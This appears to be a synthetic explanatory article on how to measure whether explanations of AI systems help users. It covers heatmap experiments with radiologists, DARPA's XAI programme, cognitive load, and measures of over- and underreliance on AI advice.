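# Measuring whether explanations of AI systems help their users, and how mental effort reduces the benefit

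## What an explanation is for, and why using one takes effort

An explanation of an AI system tells its user why the system produced a particular output, or how it works in general. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. The field grew because the machine-learning methods with the best results, especially deep neural networks, produce their outputs through millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as reasons. Engineers now have many techniques for generating explanations, but finding out whether a given explanation helps its user requires experiments with people.

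*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 113 radiologists in the United States each searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, abnormal spots that are often small and easy to overlook. An AI system gave each image a score from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly none). The experiment randomly assigned the radiologists to see either the score alone or the same score with a heatmap, which coloured the regions that counted most towards the score.

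Radiologists with the heatmap had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those without it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from healthy patients, of whom the radiologists correctly cleared about 77% with the heatmap and about 68% without it. With the heatmap, they followed the AI more often when it was right (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8% against 57.7%). The drop in overruling may be noise, since Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it and, judging by its accuracy figures, the AI misread only about five of the 50 images. But it runs against their general conclusion that heatmaps help experts overrule wrong advice. The support for that conclusion comes from their other experiment, in which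 48 Siemens factory workers inspected circuit boards and overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors with a heatmap and 86.4% without.

A hospital could reasonably call the radiologists' heatmap a success if it wanted fewer needless follow-up scans, but not if it wanted the heatmap to help its doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

### Kinds of explanation and their uses

The heatmap is a feature-based explanation, meaning that it shows which parts of the input counted for or against the AI's answer. For a loan application, the equivalent is a list of weighted factors, and for a hotel review, it is a set of highlighted words. An example-based explanation shows similar cases alongside the new one. Matt Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, include one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that displays X-rays from the AI's training data, some with the condition and some without. A counterfactual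 explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the AI to give another answer. One way to build one is to find the most similar case that the AI labels differently.

All of these concern a single output. A whole-model explanation covers the system's behaviour across cases, for instance with a small decision tree that roughly imitates a neural network. Researchers often call the two levels local and global, and Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) stress in their long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, that evaluators need to attend to the difference. Any of these explanations can be written as prose. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, participants read claims such as that windmills never generate enough energy to make up for their construction. The AI judged that claim false with 31% certainty, and some participants also read a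 passage describing which parts of the evidence had weighed most in the verdict.

People want explanations for different reasons. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists questions that a user might ask an AI system, including "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" Some users want to understand the system, which means forming an accurate mental model of how it works and when it fails. Others care about the AI only as far as it improves a decision they have to make. Users can do better at one of these aims than at the other. Turek reports that in a user study of the pneumothorax examples, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

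A separate purpose of explanations is to help users check the AI's answer, which is urgent in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An explanation that exposed such errors would be very useful. Users may also want to learn something from the AI that they can apply later without it, or to correct the system, as when a driver tells a self-driving car about a traffic rule that its training didn't cover.

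The main purpose of an explanation depends on who is asking for it. A developer wants enough detail to debug the system, while a regulator wants evidence that its decisions meet the rules. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray systems. One AI expert wanted developers to disclose which data and diseases the system had learned from. A radiologist with 24 years in the field didn't need to know about deep algorithms, "just where the answers come from", and another asked designers not to clutter the screen.

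### Effectiveness as a difference

Explanation effectiveness therefore has to be defined for a particular outcome and particular users. It is the difference an explanation makes to that outcome for those users, compared with the same system without the explanation. The usual comparison is advice alone, in which users see the AI's answer but no explanation. Comparing users who get explained advice with people who work unaided would attribute the answer's own effect to the explanation.

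The user group can change the result even when everything else stays the same. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with the relevant area marked on the image. Marking the area improved the accuracy of internists and emergency doctors by 5.66% (p = 0.042). For radiologists the improvement was 3.41%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues tested each group separately and did not test the difference between them, so the evidence that the groups differ is weaker than it looks. All the advice was also correct, so the study cannot show whether the markings would have helped anyone reject a wrong diagnosis.

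Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put the definition into mathematical form. A decision task, in their scheme, consists of the actions open to a person, the possible states of the world with their prior probabilities, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. Their example is a doctor who must decide on a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and leaving the patient alone scores some fixed amount in between. Let B be the average score of people who see the case, the AI's output and the explanation, and let B₀ be the average score of people who see the case and the output only. The behavioural value of the explanation is then

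B − B₀

and it can be negative, if people decide worse with the explanation than without.

Guo and colleagues also prove something that sounds odd at first. Suppose an ideal reasoner knows how every combination of case, output and explanation goes with the truth, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Write R for the score this reasoner can expect from a given set of information. Then

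R(case, output, explanation) = R(case, output)

so the explanation adds nothing. The reason is that software computes the explanation from the case and the output, and a computation cannot put in facts about the patient that its inputs lacked. A heatmap contains no information about the lung that was not already in the X-ray and the AI's reading of it.

No radiologist is an ideal reasoner, so the result implies that if explanations help people at all, they do so by making up for limits on what people know and how much they can work out in the time they have. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding explanations did not significantly improve decision quality, so explanations don't reliably make up for these limits. One plausible reason is that using an explanation takes up some of the same limited mental capacity it is meant to save.

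### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. It can handle only a few new items at once, and only briefly. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its materials place on working memory. Mental effort is the capacity the person actually uses, which may be less than the task demands if they skim or give up.

*Cognitive load theory*, which grew out of these limits, began with a number puzzle. In *Story of a Research Program*, John Sweller (2016) recalls asking undergraduates to turn one number into another using two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To get from 15 to 19, one multiplies (45), subtracts (16), multiplies (48) and subtracts again (19). Sweller and two research students had chosen the numbers so that the solution always alternated the two moves. The undergraduates solved the puzzles with few failures, but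 hardly any of them noticed the rule. Sweller's explanation was that they kept comparing the number they had with the number they wanted and looking for a move that would close the gap, and that holding all of this in mind left no room for noticing a pattern. He first described the theory in full in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), where he argued that solving problems in this way takes up capacity that is then unavailable for learning.

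*Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes the later form of the theory. Intrinsic load comes from the number of elements in a task that a person has to consider together, which depends on the person's knowledge as well as on the material. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item from long-term memory, while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from its letters. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what the procedure makes people do with it.

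The theory also calls the effort that goes into learning "germane load". In 1998 the same three researchers assumed that when better materials reduced extraneous load, germane load took its place. Total load should then have stayed constant, but many experiments found that it fell. The researchers now treat germane load as the share of working memory that goes to the substance of the task, and no longer as a separate load.

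Extraneous load can be easy to create. Sweller's group found that students learned algebra better from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems. The advantage vanished with geometry and physics, and the group took several years to see why. A worked solution in geometry refers to an angle ABC in the text, and the student has to find that angle in a separate diagram before either makes sense. Sweller calls this split attention. The worked solutions helped again once the researchers moved the statements onto the diagram.

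An explanation of an AI's answer can affect both kinds of load. A heatmap may let a radiologist check one patch instead of searching both lungs, which leaves fewer elements to weigh. But the radiologist also has to know what the colours mean, find the coloured patch again on the plain X-ray, and reconcile it with a score of, say, 87. If the explanation is a paragraph in a side panel, the radiologist has to look back and forth between text and image, much as the geometry student did. This extra work can outweigh the effort the explanation saves.

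This applies a theory of classroom learning to decisions at work, where people may not want to learn anything. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) also applies the intrinsic and extraneous categories to people who work with AI assistants. The findings so far are mixed, roughly as one would expect from the theory. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, short and visually clear explanations showed the most promise for reducing mental load, while explanations that were very detailed or clashed with the clinicians' own way of thinking took extra effort. Senoner's radiologists took about ten seconds per X-ray with or without the heatmap, so the explanation added no measurable time, though time is a rough guide to effort.

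*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people judging an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. When explanations were on the screen, participants looked longer at the explanation and less at the plan, but neither their confidence nor the number of suggestions they accepted changed significantly. The researchers suspect that participants read the explanation instead of checking the plan. Eye tracking can't confirm this, because it shows where people looked but not how hard they were thinking. If the researchers are right, the explanation would be counterproductive for anyone who wanted it to support checking.

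Users can also choose not to make the effort. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed an attention test placed inside the explanations. They seem to have taken the task itself seriously, so the more likely reason is that people do not read an explanation closely when the task is easy and the AI agrees with what they already thought.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

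A programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up many of these concerns. David Gunning presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Work began in May 2017 and, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, ran until 2021. DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system and must decide which to report or pursue. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions and needs to know what the vehicles can handle.

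Eleven technical teams built explainable systems. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and developed a model in which an explanation shapes the user's mental model, which in turn affects task performance and trust in the system. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator, though its independence was limited, at least early on. Gunning and Aha report that in the first phase the laboratory supplied an evaluation framework as a template, and the technical teams designed and ran the experiments on their own systems.

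The plan called for users to work under four conditions: with a system that explained everything it did, with the same system without explanations, with a version that gave partial explanations, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Gunning and Aha saw a tension between accuracy and explainability. If a team gives up some accuracy to make its system explainable, users might do better with the opaque one. The fourth condition can detect this, while comparing the same system with and without explanations cannot.

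By July 2021, according to Turek's slides, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 had a researcher to guide them. One slide gives the main takeaways:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- An explanation improves performance only if the task is hard enough for the explanation to be of help.
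- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The cognitive load of interpreting explanations can hurt users' performance.
- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The slide has no effect sizes and does not show which studies support which line. Its only cited source is a report on the first phase, dated May 2019, when the programme had about two years left. The headcount is therefore weaker support for these statements than it might seem, and each needs to be checked against experiments with published numbers.

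The evidence so far only partly supports the claim about wrong advice. Senoner's factory workers fit it, but the radiologists and the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) do not. In that study, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

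## Choosing a measure of whether an explanation helped

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations increased the share of cases in which participants either accepted the AI's advice when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong. The increase was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made no detectable difference to how often participants caught the AI's mistakes. Researchers who run such an experiment should decide beforehand which measure they will use to judge whether the explanations helped, because with enough measures, at least one will usually seem to show a benefit.

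*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), an early paper that still shapes the choice, criticized researchers for judging explanations largely by "you'll know it when you see it" and sorted evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients. In human-grounded evaluation, people (often lay people) do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a formal property of the explanation, such as how few factors it lists. Each level costs less than the one before but gives weaker evidence. For example, a shorter list of factors counts as a better explanation only if someone has already shown that shorter lists help people.

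*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) arranges its measures along the causal chain assumed in DARPA's programme, from explanation through mental model to trust and performance, with user satisfaction as an early step. Much of the later evidence concerns cases where one step did not lead to the next, so a researcher cannot simply measure whichever step is easiest and infer the rest.

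### Ratings by experts and users

The easiest measure to apply in the scheme is a checklist that experts use to judge whether an explanation has qualities such as clarity and precision. Hoffman and colleagues want these experts to be independent of the team that built the system. A checklist can catch poor drafts before any user sees them, but it doesn't test whether an explanation meets the user's needs. A precise account of how a network weighs pixels might pass and still be useless to the Thai radiologist who only wanted to know where the answers came from.

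User satisfaction is a judgement by people who have worked with the system. Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements for users to rate, such as that the explanation seems complete or that it lets them judge when to trust the system. They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which statements belonged in the scale, and dropped one about irrelevant details from the analysis because many found it confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then rated explanations of familiar technology such as cruise control. Explanations that experts had written to be good averaged 42.75 points, and deliberately bad ones averaged 30.00 (p < 0.08). This was an easy test because the bad versions were sparse and contained mistakes. It also compared the ratings with the quality the writers intended, not with what readers learned.

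A harder test is to give people an explanation with no useful content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) ran this test with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a US Social Security pension. Participants practised on ten invented cases and saw the best answer after each. A third saw only the answers, while another third also read an "actionable" explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. The remaining third read a "placebic" explanation that gave no such reason, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help.

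In those new cases, the placebic group missed the best age by an average of 3.05 years, the group without explanations by 2.87 and the actionable group by 2.52. The difference between the placebic and actionable groups was significant (p = 0.0025). Despite this difference in accuracy, the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Explanation effectiveness is measured by the difference between the actionable group and the group without explanations, which was not significant (p = 0.073), although the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

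Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction cannot replace a test of performance. Their data support this, but the equal satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence against self-ratings than they seem, because two of the three statements behind the score were about enjoying the agent and only one was about its explanations. When participants rated whether the explanations had helped them with the cases, the actionable group gave somewhat higher marks, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.091). People with smaller errors also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). Since participants filled in the survey after the test, some may have been rating how well they thought they had done.

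*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites work in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

### Tests of understanding

Many questionnaires ask users directly whether they understand the system. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* that the answers often disagree with users' test results. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people saw explanations of single outputs and then rated their own understanding. They rated it lower after taking a test of their mental model. Chromik and colleagues connect this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency of people to overestimate how well they understand a complex system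 until they have to explain how it works.

A low self-rating doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed, though. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024) rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, but said it had improved. The researchers think the explanations made people aware of how much there was to know, so they judged themselves against a higher standard the second time. If so, subtracting the first rating from the second is a poor way to measure improvement.

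In a mental model test, users produce something that a researcher can mark, such as a diagram of the system or an explanation in their own words of how it works. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study whose participants gave reasons why an AI system might fail. Researchers can also ask about particular abilities. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), participants saw an AI's answer to a question about a picture and rated whether the AI correctly recognised shapes, colours and materials. If the researcher knows what the AI can do, such ratings can reveal a faulty mental model, such as a belief that the system recognises colours when it can't. Free answers need a marking scheme, which may give high marks to someone who describes the algorithm well but doesn't know which cases it will get wrong.

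A simulation test avoids the marking problem because the AI's own output is the answer key, even when that output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two forms. In forward simulation, users see a case and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must find a change to the case that would alter it.

If an AI is usually right, people can predict most of its outputs by answering the question themselves, so their accuracy alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore had users make a first round of predictions without explanations and measured how their accuracy changed once they had seen explanations. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, also began with a round without explanations, in which participants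 judged from ten short profiles who earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then studied an AI's predictions for similar people. One group received a full written report on each, while the other could pick questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. Finally, both groups predicted the AI's outputs for the original ten profiles.

The groups started with similar scores, and the people who had picked their own questions finished with higher scores (p = 0.004), but they did not rate their understanding any higher. The best scorers had made particular use of answers that showed what would happen if a single attribute changed, yet high and low scorers alike rated this kind of answer the least useful. The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, because Mindlin and colleagues removed those who rushed, failed attention checks or did not finish. The result may not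 hold for users who pay less attention.

Marking predictions as simply right or wrong also wastes information when the AI has many options. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, tried a finer measure, which Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed for AI systems that put a value on every possible action:

loss in value = AI's value for its own choice − AI's value for the choice the user predicted

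Suppose a game-playing AI assigns a value of 60 to its chosen move. A user who predicted a move valued at 58 has a loss of 2, while a user who predicted one valued at 10 has a loss of 50. If predictions were marked only as right or wrong, both users would get the same score.

Hamid and colleagues had 69 people make 17 predictions about an AI that played an enlarged form of noughts and crosses. Each person saw one of two versions of the AI's explanations. Marking predictions right or wrong suggested a difference between the versions on one prediction, while measuring loss in value suggested differences on six. The newer version listed the AI's top five options for its previous move. This list was a good guide in three of the six cases, where the game continued much as before, but misled people in the other three, where the latest move had changed the position. Hamid and colleagues identified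 the six differences by looking at plots, so the differences need further testing. But an average over all 17 predictions could easily have hidden a flaw that a designer would want to fix.

Even a well-made simulation test may measure the wrong activity. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same simulated AI in a simulation test and a decision task. The AI judged from photographs whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was correct on 75% of the plates. Participants who received explanations saw one style for 12 plates and a second style for another 12. "Inductive" explanations showed four photographs of plates the AI considered similar, and "deductive" ones listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simulation test, 183 people predicted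 the AI's answer. In the decision task, participants were shown the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves.

People trusted and preferred the inductive explanations in the simulation test and the deductive ones in the decision task. But in the decision task, they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the inductive explanations. A developer who went by users' preferences in that task would have chosen the style that was worse for catching errors.

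Buçinca and colleagues think that a simulation test forces people to study the AI, whereas in a real decision they can choose how much attention to give it. This is plausible, but attention was not the only difference. Participants in the simulation test also saw the true fat content of each plate, so they knew whether the AI ought to say yes or no. The experiment does show that ratings from one task may not carry over to another. Simulation tests remain the obvious choice where predicting the AI is the user's job, as it is for DARPA's operator, who has to know what an autonomous vehicle will do before sending it out.

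### Trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Their answers measure an attitude, and a higher score is not always better. Mueller and colleagues count justified mistrust as a good outcome of an explanation, because users need to know which tasks they should not leave to the AI.

Explanations can also raise trust when they are uninformative or misleading. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment with a system that recommended healthy choices, in which placebic explanations raised reported trust as much as real ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite another in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations concealed the bias.

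Trust is also a weak predictor of what a particular person will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. Their review covers 22 experiments that recorded both whether users accepted the advice and whether it was right.

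### Reliance and decision accuracy

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it. The two basic rates are

overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

An invented example shows why both are needed to interpret decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Users answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. Because each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects the AI's advice is right exactly when the AI is wrong.

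| | Advice alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 6 = 78 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 80% |

Reporting only the rise in accuracy from 78% to 80% would make the explanations look like a success and hide that users caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The gain came entirely from users rejecting good advice less often, and they could also have scored 80% by accepting every answer without reading it. The explanations prevented four errors and caused two, so users were better off without them if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

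The result also depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of right advice, U the underreliance and O the overreliance. Then

accuracy = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O)

If users behave the same way but the advice is right in only 60 cases, accuracy falls from 66% with advice alone to 65% with explanations. Explanations make no difference to accuracy when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. Experimenters often add AI errors to a test to have enough of them to study, so accuracy in the test can't be assumed to hold in everyday use. They can estimate everyday accuracy by putting the test's rates of overreliance and underreliance back into the formula with the AI's real success rate, provided that users don't become more suspicious when they meet more errors.

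Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ran a test of this kind with ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia. Each doctor reviewed ten Covid-19 cases, with an AI's prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed and three styles of explanation. The doctors rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide. They preferred SHAP, a feature-based explanation that charts how far each factor pushed the prediction. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Across the 100 predictions the doctors judged, even if they accepted all 50 right ones, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, an overreliance of at least 72%. Two doctors who had described themselves as sceptical about AI agreed with 90% of the predictions.

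Nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed to this, because every doctor had them and none recorded an opinion before seeing the prediction. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Many of these cases seem to have been borderline, so some of the doctors might have reached the AI's answer on their own.

Asking for an answer before the advice appears helps to separate influence from coincidence. Schemmer and colleagues, whose 2023 scheme Raees and Papangelis describe, use two ratios. They look only at cases where either the user's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

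relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose the users in the invented example first answered without seeing the advice, and were right in 56 of the 80 cases with right advice and 12 of the 20 with wrong advice. Suppose also that nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with. With advice alone, users corrected 16 of the 24 wrong first answers for which the advice was right (67%) and kept 6 of the 12 right ones for which it was wrong (50%). With explanations, they corrected 20 of the 24 (83%) and kept 4 of the 12 (33%). These percentages rightly exclude the 56 cases in which the user and the AI were both right from the start, because the advice changed nothing there.

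Real explanations can affect the two ratios differently. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are rough, with the drop in relative self-reliance somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

The ratios use only some of the cases (12 wrong-advice cases out of 20 in the example), so an experiment needs more cases. People who have already committed to an answer may also examine the advice more critically than people who see it immediately. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did best when they had to decide for themselves first. If the finished product will show its advice immediately, a test that asks people to answer before seeing the advice may underestimate overreliance.

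Studies still differ in which measures they report. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance, while ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Twenty collected a first answer. Papers also calculate "overreliance" in different ways. The review's formula takes the number of right first answers that users changed to wrong ones and divides it by the number of cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. For the invented users with advice alone, this gives 6 ÷ 36, or 17%, while the definition above gives 70%. Readers who compare rates from two papers need to check what each divided by.

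### Time

Software can easily record the time from the appearance of a case to the user's answer. Time matters in itself when people have many cases to get through, but it is hard to interpret as a sign of anything else. Bergomi and colleagues timed two of their doctors, who spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on an explanation in the form of a decision tree. The short time may mean that the chart was clear or that the doctors did not examine it. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the chart's ease invites overreliance, while the tree encourages critical thought. Taking longer did not prevent overreliance either, since both doctors generally spent enough time on the wrong predictions and still agreed with 90% of all predictions. They were also thinking aloud, which slows people down and may make them more careful than usual. Questionnaires about mental effort can help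 to show whether a fast answer was easy or careless.

The most useful measure is the one closest to what the explanation is for, together with a second that would expose a likely failure.

| Purpose of the explanation | Main measure | Record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a first screening before user tests | Checklist completed by independent experts | Comments from a few intended users |
| Be something people want to use | Satisfaction with the explanation itself | How often users open it when they have the choice |
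| Teach users how the system works and when it fails | Mental model test | Self-rated understanding, to detect overconfidence |
| Let users anticipate the system | Simulation test, with a round before the explanations | Loss in value, if the system ranks many options |
| Help users catch the AI's mistakes | Overreliance | Underreliance, in case users have become suspicious of all advice |
| Persuade users to take advice that is better than their own answer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
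| Improve decisions | Accuracy of the intended users on the real task, weighted by the cost of each error | Overreliance, underreliance and the AI's accuracy on its own |
| Save time | Time per case | Decision accuracy |
| Teach users to do the task without the AI | Accuracy on new cases without help | Accuracy before the explanations |

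## Comparing explained advice with advice alone

Once researchers have chosen a measure, they have to decide which scores to compare, because each comparison answers a different question. A full test records accuracy on the same cases for people working alone, the AI working alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people who see the same advice with an explanation.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
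| Explained advice against advice alone | Does the explanation help? |
| Advice alone against people alone | Does the advice help? |
| Explained advice against people alone | Do the advice and the explanation help when taken together? |
| Explained advice against people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better | Would it be more accurate to leave the decision to one of them? |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines "human-AI synergy" as people and AI together performing better than either does alone. This comparison matters less where the law or safety requires a person to decide.

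The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals has all four results. People judged 46.5% of the plates correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with explained advice, according to figures collected by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The advice alone added 21.5 percentage points, and the explanations added six more. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly credit the explanations with the whole gain of 27.5 points. The AI was right on 75% of the plates, so participants given explained advice could have done slightly better by accepting every answer.

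In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Accuracy on the income task was 64% without help, 70% with advice and 73% with explained advice. On the reoffending task, the corresponding figures were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60%. The researchers concluded that the AI's predictions tended to help, but that explaining them had no additional benefit.

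Many studies don't compare results with and without explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, found that 69.1% of the studies compared heatmaps with a baseline without them, and only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed.

### When people and the AI are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI alone was more accurate than people with explained advice in each earlier experiment that had reported benefits from explanations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with explained advice 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that merely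 sounds convincing.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used for US law school admission. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or, for the logic questions, one or two sentences written by the researchers. Some explanations covered only the AI's answer, and others also covered its second choice. An "adaptive" version added the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. Each group had about 100 people.

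| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | about 88% | about 58% |
| Advice with confidence score | 89% | about 90% | about 70% |
| The same, with the AI's answer explained | 88% | about 92% | about 69% |

(The approximate figures rest partly on values that Schemmer and colleagues collected, some of which they had to read off charts.)

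On all three tasks, people with advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but none of the explanations helped significantly more than the confidence score. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tendency in a study of 41 medical practitioners, who were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations but no better at identifying the incorrect ones.

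Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less from seeing such obvious errors.

The comparison group in this experiment saw a confidence score along with the AI's advice. The results therefore show that explanations added little beyond the score, which is much easier to provide. The experiment didn't measure how much explanations would have added to advice alone.

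Even when people and an AI are equally accurate, they can correct each other only if they make mistakes on different cases, and few book reviews were hard for people but easy for the AI. Relative skill also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

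Testing on cases where people and the AI are equally accurate is the right way to find out whether explanations help users tell good advice from bad. It is less suited to predicting what will happen when a company deploys an AI that is much better than its users, because explanations might then improve decisions merely by persuading users to follow the AI. Such a company should also test the explanations on an ordinary sample of cases.

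### Cases, feedback and pay

An AI with 84% accuracy makes eight mistakes in 50 reviews, and the AI in the logic task made seven in 20 questions. About 100 people per group judged each mistake, but they all judged the same seven or eight. If the highlights in two of those reviews happened to be unusually persuasive, recruiting another thousand people would not correct for it, and the researchers would need more cases instead.

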